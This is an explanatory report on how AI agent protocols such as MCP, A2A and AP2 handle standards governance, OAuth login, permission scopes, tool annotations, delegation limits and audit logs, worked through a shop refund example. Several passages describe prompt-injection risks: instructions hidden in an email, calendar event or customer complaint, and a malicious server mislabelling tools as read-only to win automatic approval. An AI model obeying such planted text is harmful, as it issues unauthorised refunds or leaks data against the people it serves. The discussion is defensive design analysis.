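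Some banks and data-centre operators relied on the old method to read traffic inside their own networks for legitimate purposes: finding faults, catching fraud and satisfying regulators. In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the IETF to keep the method. Engineers later proposed ways to give network operators a copy of the keys under TLS 1.3, but none won the working group's consensus, and the last serious attempt failed at a meeting in London in March 2018.

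That November ETSI, a European standards body with roots in telecommunications, published a variant that did roughly what the IETF had refused to do. The server reuses one key and shares it with the operator's monitoring equipment. ETSI first called the variant Enterprise TLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected, but did not change the design. In 2019 the American government's database of software vulnerabilities added an entry for the protocol because it lacks forward secrecy.

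The IETF's refusal therefore determined what could be called TLS, but not what servers did. Browser makers had stopped unencrypted HTTP/2 by refusing to support it, but they couldn't stop this variant the same way because only the server has to change. An ordinary browser connects to such a server normally unless it notices the server reusing a key. Many controls on agents have this weakness. The shop in the refund example can see whether the fraud firm's agent asks for a credential, but not whether the firm keeps a log or how many of its other programs share the customer's data.

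### Other places to write the rules

The IETF already shapes MCP's login process because it maintains OAuth. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list for free, and participants speak as individuals, although most have employers with an interest in the outcome. Security specialists from outside the working group review each standard before it is published and can delay it. In MCP, the same eight people judge security, usefulness and everything else. A sponsor that took its protocol to the IETF from the start would have faced a stricter review and probably a longer wait.

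The W3C hosts community groups that anyone can join, as well as groups for its paying members. Engineers from Google and Microsoft have used a community group to develop WebMCP, a way for a web page to offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A community group's report isn't a W3C standard, but the history of HTML suggests that browser makers will decide what happens to WebMCP either way.

In ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, each national body has one vote. Its standards often take about three years to write, much longer than an MCP release cycle, but governments and large buyers take them seriously. In 2023, ISO and its sister organization for electrical standards published a standard for managing AI, which requires organizations to control their risks but does not specify the format of agents' messages. NIST, the American standards agency, joined the AAIF this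 year as an associate without a vote.

Some of the people the controls protect are missing from nearly all of these places. Neither the customer in the refund example nor the clerk whose name appears in the log has a seat. The AAIF named no consumer organization among its members at its founding or in October 2026. ISO does give consumer groups a formal way to take part, and campaigners sat in the W3C's Do Not Track group, though Consumer Watchdog walked out. Small shops, which have no security staff and would benefit most from strict defaults, rarely send anyone either.

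Banks and card companies can partly represent customers' interests. American Express and JPMorgan Chase are Gold members of the AAIF, and the Linux Foundation announced in August that Visa and Wells Fargo had joined them. These companies lose money to fraud, so they have good reason to press for strong authentication, but less reason to press for a record that would let a customer prove that the bank's own agent made a mistake.

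## Authentication in the agent protocols

A bank that wanted stronger authentication in MCP would have to work mostly within OAuth, because MCP's login process uses a subset of OAuth's rules. Parecki (2025) points out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth doesn't specify how the person granting access proves who she is, so a service can use a password, a fingerprint or her employer's login system. Aaron Parecki edits OAuth documents at the IETF and directs identity standards at Okta, which sells login systems.

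### An OAuth login

The login in the refund example involves the clerk, the client inside the shop's AI application, the authorization server and the payment company's MCP server. That last server controls what OAuth calls the resource, here the power to issue refunds. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the same sequence for an assistant that fetches a document.

1. The client sends the refund request without a token. The payment server refuses it and returns the address of a file that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
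2. The client reads the file, picks an authorization server and fetches a second file, which gives the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
3. The client makes up a long random secret and computes its hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can work out the secret. It opens the authorization server's login page in the clerk's browser and sends along the hash, its own identifier and the address of the payment server.
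4. The clerk logs in and approves the request. The client never sees her password.
5. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
6. The client sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server, which hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 3 and issues the token.
7. The client repeats its request with the token attached. The payment server checks that the token is still valid and that it is the server the token names.

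The code travels through the browser, where other software might intercept it, but a thief can't exchange it for a token without the secret. This safeguard is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The token needs protecting too, because the client sends it with every later request and the payment server accepts it from anyone who presents it. This kind of token is called a bearer token. If it lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can issue refunds until it expires.

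### The editor who resigned

Bearer tokens were part of a bitter dispute among OAuth's designers. In the first version, a client signed each request with a secret key, so a thief who copied one request couldn't make a different one. Developers often got the signatures wrong, so OAuth 2.0 dropped them and relied on TLS to encrypt the connection instead. Eran Hammer, the lead editor, resigned in 2012 and took his name off the document. By his own account, reprinted by Financial Cryptography, he had worked on it for three years and more than two dozen drafts. He thought compromises in the working group had made the standard worse. *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (Carvalho, 2012) reports his verdict that its tokens were "inherently less secure as specified".

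The people who stayed were not impressed. In a thread on the IETF's mailing list, one participant, apparently the working group's co-chair Hannes Tschofenig, complained that many of those commenting hadn't looked at the document. That may have been true, but it didn't answer Hammer, who had edited the document. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check* has a better reply. Hammer had described a conflict between the needs of consumer websites and those of large companies, and the Forrester analyst thought this division meant less than it used to. She had long been optimistic about OAuth, and its later spread supported her view. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 that October.

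Security specialists then spent years publishing corrections and additions as separate documents. *OAuth for MCP* (Parecki, 2025) gives some idea of what developers faced, with one slide that lists fifteen numbered standards and about twenty other terms. OAuth 2.1, still a draft, combines the main lessons in one document. It requires PKCE and removes two older methods, one that sent the token through the browser and one in which the user typed her password into the client. It does not bring back compulsory signatures. MCP started from the 2.1 draft, so it avoided some of the early mistakes, but its clients still send bearer tokens, and part of Hammer's objection applies to them.

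### MCP's first login rules

MCP had no authorization framework when Anthropic launched it in November 2024. Many early servers were small programs on the user's own computer, where a login would have protected little. *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a den.dev post by Den Delimarsky, then at Microsoft, argues that authorization mattered less for such servers than for those on the open internet. Developers could still add a login to an online server, but clients had no common way to handle it.

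The revision of 26 March 2025, released the day OpenAI announced its support, filled the gap. Its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes a "comprehensive authorization framework" built on OAuth 2.1. Some of the framework's rules were strict, requiring PKCE from every client and encryption for every login address.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had less sensible rules about who should run the login. It allowed a separate authorization server, but clients had to look for the login instructions at the tool server's own address. A developer who wanted to offer a refund tool therefore found it hard to avoid running an authorization server as well. Delimarsky objected that most developers aren't security experts and shouldn't have to build such a system from scratch. PayPal worked around the problem by giving its MCP server its own login address, which immediately sent the user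 on to PayPal's ordinary login page.

Parecki proposed a cleaner solution on 3 April 2025, and Delimarsky worked on a draft with Microsoft's security staff, Anthropic's David Soria Parra and others. The June 2025 revision adopted it. The tool server now publishes the file in step 1, which names the authorization server, and then only has to check tokens. A payment company can use its existing login system. The IETF had published the file's format only eight weeks before the revision, after Parecki argued for it there in 2023.

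The same revision included Delimarsky's rule, which requires clients to name the server for which they want a token. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change list gives the purpose as "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". Suppose the shop's assistant uses twelve servers that trust the same authorization server, and an intruder controls one of them. Without the rule, a token sent to the intruder's server might also open the other eleven. The rule prevents this if the other servers check which server a token is for, but WorkOS says developers often leave out that check.

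### How a client identifies itself

Step 3 works only if the client has an identifier that the authorization server recognizes. Traditionally, a developer registers each application with each service by hand. Registering 50 AI applications with each of the 2,000 servers that MCP's registry listed in late 2025 would take 100,000 registrations. MCP's first solution was dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself on first contact.

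Anyone can use an open registration address, and a new client can enter any name and return address. Registrations also pile up. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes poorly built clients that register again at every login, and authorization servers that delete old registrations but have no way to notify the clients, which can leave users stuck.

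Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Parecki proposed the replacement, which became part of the November 2025 revision. The developer puts a small file on the application's website that gives the application's name and the addresses a login may return to. The file's address serves as the client's identifier. The 50 applications need 50 files. An impostor can copy the name but can't change the return addresses in a file on someone else's website.

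This works less well for desktop programs, which receive the code at a local address that other programs on the same computer can also use. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, acknowledge that a malicious program could still pass itself off as the real client there. They leave a full solution for later and recommend that authorization servers show an extra warning. They also worry that adding another registration method would make an already confusing process more confusing. MCP recommends the new method and deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, but authorization servers that rely on dynamic registration may keep using it.

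### Checking who issued the reply

An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and one of them could be dishonest. In a mix-up attack, the attacker makes the client attribute an honest server's reply to the dishonest one, so the client sends the dishonest server a code meant for the honest one. The July 2026 revision reduces this risk by having the authorization server put its name in the reply. The client compares this with the name it recorded before sending the user to log in, and stops if they differ.

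Emily Lauber's proposal, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (2026), which Carleton sponsored, describes two OAuth defences against mix-ups. One is to identify the issuer in the authorization response. The other is to give every authorization server a different return address, which a client can't do if it has put a fixed list of return addresses in a public file. MCP's preferred solution to the registration problem uses such a file, so it had ruled out the second defence eight months before the project required clients to use the first.

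Under the new rule, clients MUST check the name if it is there, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it. If a server doesn't send a name and hasn't announced that it does, the client continues with the login. Lauber's reason is that many existing servers don't send one, and the maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST later. Kaixuan Luo, who has studied these attacks, favoured a mandatory rule for MCP in a December 2025 message that Bartlett quotes in *OAuth 2.1*, a thread on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. Luo pointed out that MCP already requires authorization servers to publish a file where clients can find the right name.

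A separate proposal in the same revision, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), forbids clients to use their own credentials with any authorization server except the one that issued them. Clients must also register again if a tool server changes its authorization server. Otherwise, a client could send one company a secret it had agreed with another.

Most of these safeguards are older than MCP, as Tabata noted of the July changes.

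| Safeguard | Published by the IETF | In MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Secret that protects the code (PKCE) | September 2015 | Required from March 2025 |
| Client names the server it wants a token for | February 2020 | Required from June 2025 |
| Authorization server names itself in its reply | March 2022 | Clients check it from July 2026; servers need not send it |
| Tool server names its authorization server | April 2025 | Required from June 2025 |
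| Client identifies itself by a file on its website | Still a draft | Recommended from November 2025 |

The dates give some support to the theory that security follows adoption. A defence against mix-up attacks existed three years before MCP adopted OAuth, and MCP added it sixteen months after that adoption, following hundreds of millions of downloads. But in December 2025 IETF specialists were still debating whether to make the defence mandatory, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on MCP's sponsors alone. MCP added the missing rule about naming the server in less than three months, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a strategy. MCP also had a login framework within four months of its launch, whereas Kubernetes took far longer to get usable access control.

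### Authorization is still optional

Authorization is still OPTIONAL in the current specification, as in every revision since March 2025, so these rules apply only to implementations that choose to support it. A server on the internet that supports it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, so a developer with a good reason can use another method and still conform. A server that runs on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT follow them and instead takes its credentials, often long-lived keys, from the computer's settings.

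Some servers have good reasons not to require a login. A server that publishes weather forecasts has nothing to protect, and a login would only put people off. A server on a company's private network may rely on the network's own controls. But the specification also makes login optional for servers that issue refunds.

A narrower rule would require a login for any tool that can change something. MCP has let servers label tools as read-only or destructive since March 2025, so the distinction already exists in the protocol. The server's developer writes the labels and could get them wrong, but a conformance test could at least catch a server that runs a tool labeled destructive without requiring a login.

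The same distinction applies to any count of open servers. If a scan found that 400 of 1,000 public servers answered without a login, and 300 of those offered only public information, the other 100 would be the concern. A simple count would also treat a server that accepts a fixed key as protected, but such a key often has no expiry date and, when a team shares it, can't identify who made a request. An OAuth token can have an expiry date and identify the user. A survey that recorded only whether servers required a login would miss this difference, and one that ignored usage might be counting thousands of abandoned experiments.

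### Putting the employer in charge

In an ordinary OAuth login, the clerk decides whether the assistant may use the payment server, and her employer may not know what she decided. Parecki gives the example of an employee who connects ChatGPT to Asana, a project management tool. The company can see from its identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, that she logged in to Asana, but not that ChatGPT now has access to her account there.

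The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension gives that decision to the identity provider. The clerk logs in to the AI application with her work account. When the application needs the payment server, it asks the identity provider, which checks her company's policy. If the policy allows support staff to use that server, the identity provider issues a short-lived signed statement to that effect. The application exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at the payment company's authorization server, and the clerk never sees an approval screen.

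This is a real improvement for a large company. Without the extension, 200 employees who each use twelve tools would have to approve 2,400 connections, and when one of them left, somebody would have to find and cancel twelve. With it, an administrator closes one account. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* adds that companies can use shorter-lived tokens, because renewing one no longer interrupts anybody. It also quotes Supabase's security chief, who says that using the company's database through Claude used to require either making people owners of the organization's account or giving the whole team personal access tokens. People take shortcuts like handing out tokens when the secure method is inconvenient.

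The extension also suits companies that sell identity systems. Parecki alone wrote the original proposal, and *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) links to a test implementation that Okta maintains. Okta calls itself the leader of the underlying protocol, Cross App Access, and promotes it to software makers by saying that their customers can then connect to Okta's "identity and policy engine" (Okta, 2026). Every tool that supports the extension makes an identity provider more useful to the company that pays for it. In the terms of the economic theory, cheap connections between AI tools are the complement to what Okta sells, which is the place where a company sets its policy.

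The proposal may still be a good one. The specification is open, and Microsoft, which competes with Okta in identity systems, has added support for it to its code editor. But Okta has had a practical advantage. It was the only identity provider that Claude supported when Anthropic introduced the feature in June 2026, and WorkOS reports that it still was when the feature became generally available. The Model Context Protocol's authorization group is open to anyone but particularly seeks identity vendors as members. It can advise on whether a control belongs in the core or in an extension, though the maintainers decide. Vendors know the subject and have the staff to attend, but a shop with five employees and no identity provider is unlikely to be represented.

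The extension is off by default, and it works only if the identity provider, the AI application and the tool's authorization server all support it. If half of each group supported it, independently of the others, it would work in one combination out of eight. Seven companies' tools supported it in Claude at launch, including Asana, Figma and Supabase, and Datadog, Notion and Slack followed. Where the extension doesn't work, employees approve connections one at a time. Even where it does, Anthropic lets administrators choose whether to make it the only way to connect. If they don't, an employee may still link a personal account to a work tool.

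Putting this control in the core would make little sense, because people who use an AI assistant at home have no employer to ask. Model Context Protocol describes individual approval as ideal for consumers. Businesses also have reason not to rely on the control too heavily. One mistake in the identity provider's policy can open every tool at once, and a break-in at the provider is worse than a break-in at any single tool. Okta disclosed in October 2023 that an intruder had got into its customer support system. A company with good security staff will probably still be safer with one well-guarded system than with 2,400 separate approvals.

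The treatment of agents that work without a person is harder to defend. An agent that processes refunds overnight has no clerk to log in for it. The March 2025 framework described a method for such cases in the core text, and recommended that servers support whichever methods suited their users. Model Context Protocol now lists an official extension for this method, which, like the one for employers, is inactive until a client supports it. Unattended agents are becoming more common, and a payment company has more reason to check their identity than that of other agents.

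### Signed cards in A2A

In A2A, the shop's agent needs to know whether an Agent Card belongs to the fraud firm. If the shop's client fetches the card over an encrypted connection from the fraud firm's website, the site's certificate already shows that the card came from that address. MCP's client identification files rely on the same kind of trust in a web address.

A signature helps when the card arrives by another route, such as a directory of agents or a copy stored by a gateway. The firm signs the card with a private key that only it holds, and the shop's client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the card on the way, for instance by replacing the address where callers send their data. A2A doesn't require a signature, so a client that required one would have to reject agents that follow the standard but have unsigned cards.

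Making signatures compulsory would not be enough to stop an impostor. A criminal can register a web address one letter different from the fraud firm's and sign a card with his own key. The signature will be valid, but it proves only that the holder of the key wrote the card, so the shop still has to know whose key it is. The signature also doesn't prove that the card is true, since a firm can sign a card that claims a skill its agent doesn't have.

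*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic gap in the agent protocols. It classes the skills on an Agent Card as self-declared descriptions and proposes that whoever supplies a skill should issue a signed credential for it, tied to one particular agent. Each agent would also carry an identity card that separately establishes who wrote the software, which version is running, who operates it and in what setting. An intruder who took over the operator's systems could then not pass off altered code as the developer's. The idea is attractive, but *InterSAGE* is still a design, without performance tests or detailed proofs, and adopting it would be a lot of work for a small firm that has so far managed without signing anything.

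The shop has an easier way to protect itself in the meantime. Because it has a contract with the fraud firm, it can record the firm's web address and public key at signing and configure its client to refuse any others. This doesn't work for agents that find each other without any prior dealings, which is the use that A2A's sponsors advertise most. In that case, the caller has little to rely on except the web address and the claims in the card.

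## Permission scoping in the agent protocols

A shop that has recorded the fraud firm's key knows whose agent it is dealing with, but it still has to decide what that agent may do. OAuth expresses these permissions as scopes, which are short labels on a token, such as "refunds:write". The authorization server grants the scope, and the tool server decides what it permits. The scope that lets the assistant send $80 to the customer on order 4471 also lets it send $8,000 to somebody else, unless the payment company adds its own checks.

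Coarse labels work well enough for ordinary programs because a developer has already decided which calls each one will make. The IETF draft *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) notes that the services and permissions such software needs are known in advance. Agents find services while they run, and may need a decision long after the user started them. Darapaneni and colleagues accordingly distinguish access control, which governs the data a program can reach, from action control, which applies when the program acts and governs what it infers, which tools it uses and what it does.

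MCP offers several instruments for this, most of them weakly worded.

| Instrument | Force of the rule | Who enforces it | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes, and requests for more | Recommended, where a server supports authorization | Tool server | Clarified that clients keep earlier scopes when they ask for more |
| Tool annotations | Optional for servers; clients MUST distrust them unless they trust the server | Nobody, though a host may act on them | No change listed |
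| Host asks before a call | Recommended | Host | No change listed |
| Server asks during a call | Optional | Server, relying on the client | Rebuilt, and limited to calls in progress |
| Roots | Servers SHOULD respect them | Server, if it chooses | Deprecated |

The firmest rule is in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which requires that servers MUST "implement proper access controls". The page doesn't define "proper", so a conformance test could hardly check whether a server complies.

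### Scopes that accumulate

When a client first calls without a token, the server SHOULD list the scopes the call needs, and the client SHOULD request only those. If the server lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published file, which should contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every scope in that file, clients will request all of them in that case.

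When an agent needs more permissions partway through a job, MCP uses a process called step-up authorization, in which the server returns an error naming the missing scope and the client asks the user to grant it. Both steps are recommended but not required. The server can make the required scope depend on the details of the call. For example, a payment company could require "refunds:large" for any refund above $50. This would add a limit on amounts to MCP, though under a label that only that company understands.

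Under the July 2026 clarification, a client that requests a new scope should also request the ones it already had. Otherwise, the new token might lack a permission that the agent still needs. But this means that tokens accumulate permissions over time. An assistant that reads an order at nine, issues a refund at ten and corrects an address at eleven still has all three permissions in the afternoon, even if it only reads orders from then on. If it then follows an instruction hidden in an email, it can use all three.

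WorkOS identifies a related gap. Sometimes a client already has the necessary permissions, but the server still needs to confirm that the right person is requesting a particular action. MCP has no standard way to make the user reauthenticate for a single call. A server that uses step-up authorization for this purpose ends up giving the client a broader token, even though the goal was tighter control.

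Support for step-up is also uneven. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor complained of having to log out and start again to grant one more permission. A developer found that OpenAI's instructions for building apps differ from MCP's on how a server should ask for more scopes, and described this on OpenAI's forum in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but people who have to log out to add a permission will be tempted to grant everything at the start.

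### Tools that describe their own risk

The read-only and destructive labels on tools are two of the four yes-or-no hints that MCP calls annotations. The others indicate whether a call is safe to repeat and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. MCP treats a tool without annotations as risky on all four.

Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, describes the compromise. Every annotation is a hint, clients must distrust hints from servers they don't trust, and each client decides how much weight to give the rest.

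Spahr-Summers's question is harder to answer than it looks because a client can safely believe a server that says its tool is dangerous, but the defaults already assume this. If a client follows the defaults, a hint can change its behaviour only by indicating that a tool is safer, and the client has to trust the server to rely on that. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex may automatically approve a tool marked read-only but always requires the user's approval for one marked destructive. A malicious server would therefore mark its tool read-only. The blog post acknowledges that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, so the distinction between trusted and untrusted servers makes little difference in practice.

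Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a registry could check annotations against the source code, and companies could then base rules on them. This is sensible for a company that limits its staff to a vetted list. Stacklok sells software for managing MCP servers, so it would benefit if companies did this, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

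Accurate labels can still mislead, because the danger may come from combining tools. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in a calendar event, which an agent with a calendar tool and a tool for running code could then carry out. Neither tool's label would reveal this risk. By March 2026, people had filed five proposals for new annotations, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running into gaps in their own products. The July revision adopted none of the five.

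### Asking the user

The specification recommends that users always be able to refuse a tool call and that the host show them what it is about to send. Some rules are firmer for elicitation, MCP's term for a server asking the user questions during a call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients that support elicitation to show which server is asking and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Servers may not ask for passwords or payment credentials in an ordinary form. They must send the user to a web page instead, so that the client never sees what the user types.

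The web page has another advantage for a payment company. With a form, the company receives only the client's report that the clerk accepted, and it can't check whether she pressed the button or a badly written client answered for her. The company can identify her directly on its own page. Neither method works if the client doesn't support it, because servers aren't allowed to send a question in a mode that the client hasn't declared. If the client supports neither, the company has to refuse the refund or pay it without asking.

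More approval prompts don't necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose the clerk handles 60 customers a day, the assistant makes five tool calls for each, and she has to approve every call. She sees 300 prompts a day. If one call in 3,000 is harmful, she meets one about every ten working days, and by then she will probably have stopped reading the prompts, as most Android users did with the permission list. If the host asked only about refunds above $50, and one customer in ten qualified, she would see six prompts a day and might read them. MCP's four hints can't express that rule, because a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same tool with the same hints.

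According to the blog post, developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. Large companies want more annotations. The IETF draft *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) reduces confirmations by bundling the scopes that a whole workflow needs. The user approves only once, but she approves more than any one step requires, and before the agent has reached most of the steps.

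### Was Roots a safeguard?

Roots let a client tell a server which folders on the user's computer were in bounds. The November 2025 text, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), said that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The July 2026 text, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". The feature itself had not become weaker, because an earlier guide for developers, Model Context Protocol (2025), had already explained that roots did not enforce security restrictions.

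Some people believed the stronger wording. On 18 May 2026, Adobe's *Using roots to enforce scope* (2026) told developers to configure roots "as strict security boundaries". By then, Van Gent's proposal to deprecate the feature, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026), had been public for a month. Van Gent argued that few clients supported Roots, that servers didn't have to respect it, and that other methods were more explicit. He also argued that removing it would improve security, because Roots shows servers the layout of the user's files.

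Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, explains that the project's own example server for reading and writing files checks every path against a list of allowed folders and refuses anything outside it. The person who starts the server can set the list, but the documentation recommended letting the client supply it through Roots. The client's list then completely replaced the original and could change while the server was running, so a client could use Roots to widen a limit that the person had set at the start. The safeguard was the server's own check, which doesn't need Roots.

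The deprecation therefore removes little protection and has the benefit of ending the confusion that misled Adobe. But users lose the only standard way to give any server a folder limit and change it as they work. The suggested replacements are also not equally safe. A server's configuration can restrain the model because a person writes it. A tool's parameters are usually filled in by the model, including any folder named there, so a hidden instruction could change the folder. A developer who replaces Roots with a parameter and adds no check in the server would have no boundary.

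### A $50 limit and a second agent

Delegation is harder to control because the first agent's limit has to be passed on with the task. Suppose the shop allows its agent, A, to refund up to $50. A customer's toaster arrives dented, and A asks B, an agent run by a returns company, to deal with it. B can refund up to $500 through its own account with the payment company, because it works for many shops.

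A's message to B contains some identifiers, a credential that identifies the shop, and the text "refund this customer, up to $50". A2A has no field for the limit, so it appears only in the text. B's language model will usually follow it. But if a line in the customer's complaint leads B to request a $400 refund, the payment company receives a valid request from a firm that may refund up to $500, and pays. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than the requester uses that authority on the requester's behalf.

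A2A's authorization rules are good, but they don't define what the clerk's approval covers. According to AGNTCY, agents must check a caller's rights on every operation, which stops another of B's customers from reading or cancelling A's Task. An Agent Card can list the scopes that each skill requires, so A knows which ones it needs, but the card doesn't specify what A may spend. If B pauses to ask for the clerk's approval, the current draft forbids B to treat the pause as permission or to assume that one approval covers later messages on the same Task.

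To enforce the limit, the payment company would need a token that contains it.

| Content of the token | In the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved, and which agents act | The clerk, through A, then B | The payment company sees only B |
| Payee | The card that paid for the toaster | B refunds a stranger |
| Amount | $50 in total | B refunds $400 |
| Expiry | 15 minutes | Somebody uses the token next month |
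| Task | This complaint only | B reuses the token for another job |
| Key | One that B alone holds | A thief uses a copied token |

The limit has to apply to the total refunded. If the token capped only each refund at $50, an agent that issued one refund a second could pay out $45,000 before the token expired. To enforce the total, the payment company would have to keep a running sum for each token. B could pass the job to a third agent with the same limit or a lower one, but not a higher one.

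AGNTCY has published an illustration of such a token, though it doesn't issue them yet. The token names the user, two agents in order, the Task, an expiry time, a key and the permitted action. The action in the example is restarting a computer service, so the token has no amount or payee. It lists permitted actions in a format that the IETF standardized for OAuth in 2023, and the standard's examples include a payment. MCP's authorization text names ten standards that it builds on, but not this one. The technology for a $50 limit has therefore existed for longer than either protocol, but the shop, the returns company and the payment company have not agreed to use it.

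Several groups are working on a common format. The IETF draft *AAP* (2026) proposes short-lived grants, a signed statement for each handoff between agents, and a limit on how long a permission can keep working after it is cancelled. A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets an agent request a specific signed credential while a Task is running. Neither document shows that the companies concerned will adopt a common format, because anyone can post an IETF draft, many drafts lapse, and the A2A extension is still experimental.

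### Payment mandates

Agent permissions have come closest to a usable limit in purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records, a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for how the user pays. Nishant Kaushik, the technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, explains that each mandate starts open and later closes. Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a kettle for at most $60 by Friday. The open mandates record her budget and the cards she allows. When the agent finds a kettle for $48, the closed mandates tie that amount to that order. She doesn't have to be present for the purchase, and the records can serve as evidence if she disputes the charge.

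The AP2 specification gives each party things to verify, and each has a reason to do so, because a shop or card company that accepts a bad payment may have to bear the loss. Most of MCP's instruments provide no such incentive. But AP2 covers purchases, so it wouldn't help the shop with its $50 refund.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, and a working group there will develop it alongside a related design from Mastercard. AP2 has many announced supporters, but use seems to be small. Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a tracker from a company that analyses websites, still rated adoption in July as "early pilots" with a flat trend. Low demand may be part of the reason. In an April survey by Product.ai, cited by Forkast, only 14 percent of consumers trusted AI to make purchases without direct verification. People who want to approve the final order themselves have less use for an open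 mandate.

### Permission manifests

Agents that click through ordinary web pages use neither MCP nor A2A. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a website publish a small file listing what agents may do there. The file can forbid clicks on certain buttons, limit an agent to ten posts an hour, or require a person's confirmation before it follows a link. It can also direct agents to an MCP server or A2A agent. A travel site could let agents check seats but require human approval before they pay for a booking.

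The model is robots.txt, the file that sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Compliance with it is also voluntary, and major search engines generally comply while many scrapers don't. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply too, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the rest. This is plausible where the site and the agent's maker mostly share the same interests. A site can count posts, but it can't check whether a person really confirmed a booking, just as a browser couldn't check whether an advertiser honoured Do Not Track.

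They also expect that owners of sites funded by advertising may not want the bargain. Amazon, which sells both goods and advertisements, might well be one of them. There is little sign so far that many sites publish the file or that the makers of the largest agents have promised to read it.

### Should gateways do this instead?

Companies that sell gateways argue that permissions belong in gateways. PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Roots?* distinguishes the scope a client declares from the scope that is enforced, and the company offers to refuse calls whose details fall outside an approved range. The MCP maintainers largely agree, though they aren't selling a gateway in that post. They advise that if a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, it is really a contract and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the agent.

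This argument is strong on enforcement, because a gateway applies one rule to every server and doesn't depend on a model behaving well. A gateway can also apply rule changes quickly. AGNTCY's policy software checks its rules at each call, so a change can apply to the next refund instead of waiting for a token to expire. The July 2026 revision made gateways more useful by letting a server mark a tool's parameters to be copied into request headers. A payment company could mark the refund amount, provided it sends whole cents, because the rules exclude decimal numbers. The shop's gateway could then block any refund above 5,000 cents without reading the message body.

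But a gateway can enforce rules only on traffic that passes through it. Traffic between a host and a server on the same computer normally doesn't cross the network, and clients using such a local connection may ignore the marked parameters. A's message to B passes through the shop's gateway, but the refund that B then orders from its own systems does not. A shop with five employees probably has no gateway.

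Gateways also need protocol fields they can check. MCP puts tool names in its headers, but A2A messages have no equivalent. AGNTCY has sketched an extension in which the caller states the skill it wants and the resources involved, but nobody has registered such an extension. The receiving agent would still have to compare the declaration with the work it does, because a caller could declare an order look-up and ask for a refund in the text. Under AGNTCY's rule, a declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do.

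## Audit logging in the agent protocols

Gateways and permissions will sometimes let through a call they should have stopped. The shop then needs records to find out what happened. People use the word "log" for several kinds of record.

A diagnostic message, such as "connection to the payments database failed, retrying", helps a developer fix a program. A trace links the steps of one job across several programs. The program that starts the job generates a random identifier and sends it with each request, and every program that does part of the work reports its step with that identifier, a start time and a duration. The shop's engineers could learn from a trace that a refund took four seconds because the fraud check took three. An audit log also has to show on whose authority each step happened, and it should reveal whether anyone has altered it.

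A trace can look like an audit log because it also follows a job from company to company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn against confusing the two, because companies typically keep only a sample of their traces and soon delete them. If the shop kept one trace in a hundred, it would have traces for about four of its four hundred unexplained refunds.

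The usual way to reveal tampering is to store a hash of each entry in the next one. If an employee at the payment company changes an $80 refund to $60, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The employee could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. Even then, the hashes can't reveal a refund that nobody logged.

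### A record of the $80 refund

Nwodo and Garg list the minimum fields for an audit record. The table applies their list to the refund for order 4471 and adds the time, the clerk's approval and the link to the previous entry.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Whether the clerk was at work |
| Identities, in order | The clerk, the shop's assistant, the program that sent the call | Whether a person asked for the refund |
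| Server and tool | Payment company's server, "issue refund" | What the agent did |
| Inputs | Order 4471, $80, the card that paid (number masked) | How much money went, and to whom |
| Approval | The question the clerk saw, and her answer | Whether she agreed to this refund or to something vaguer |
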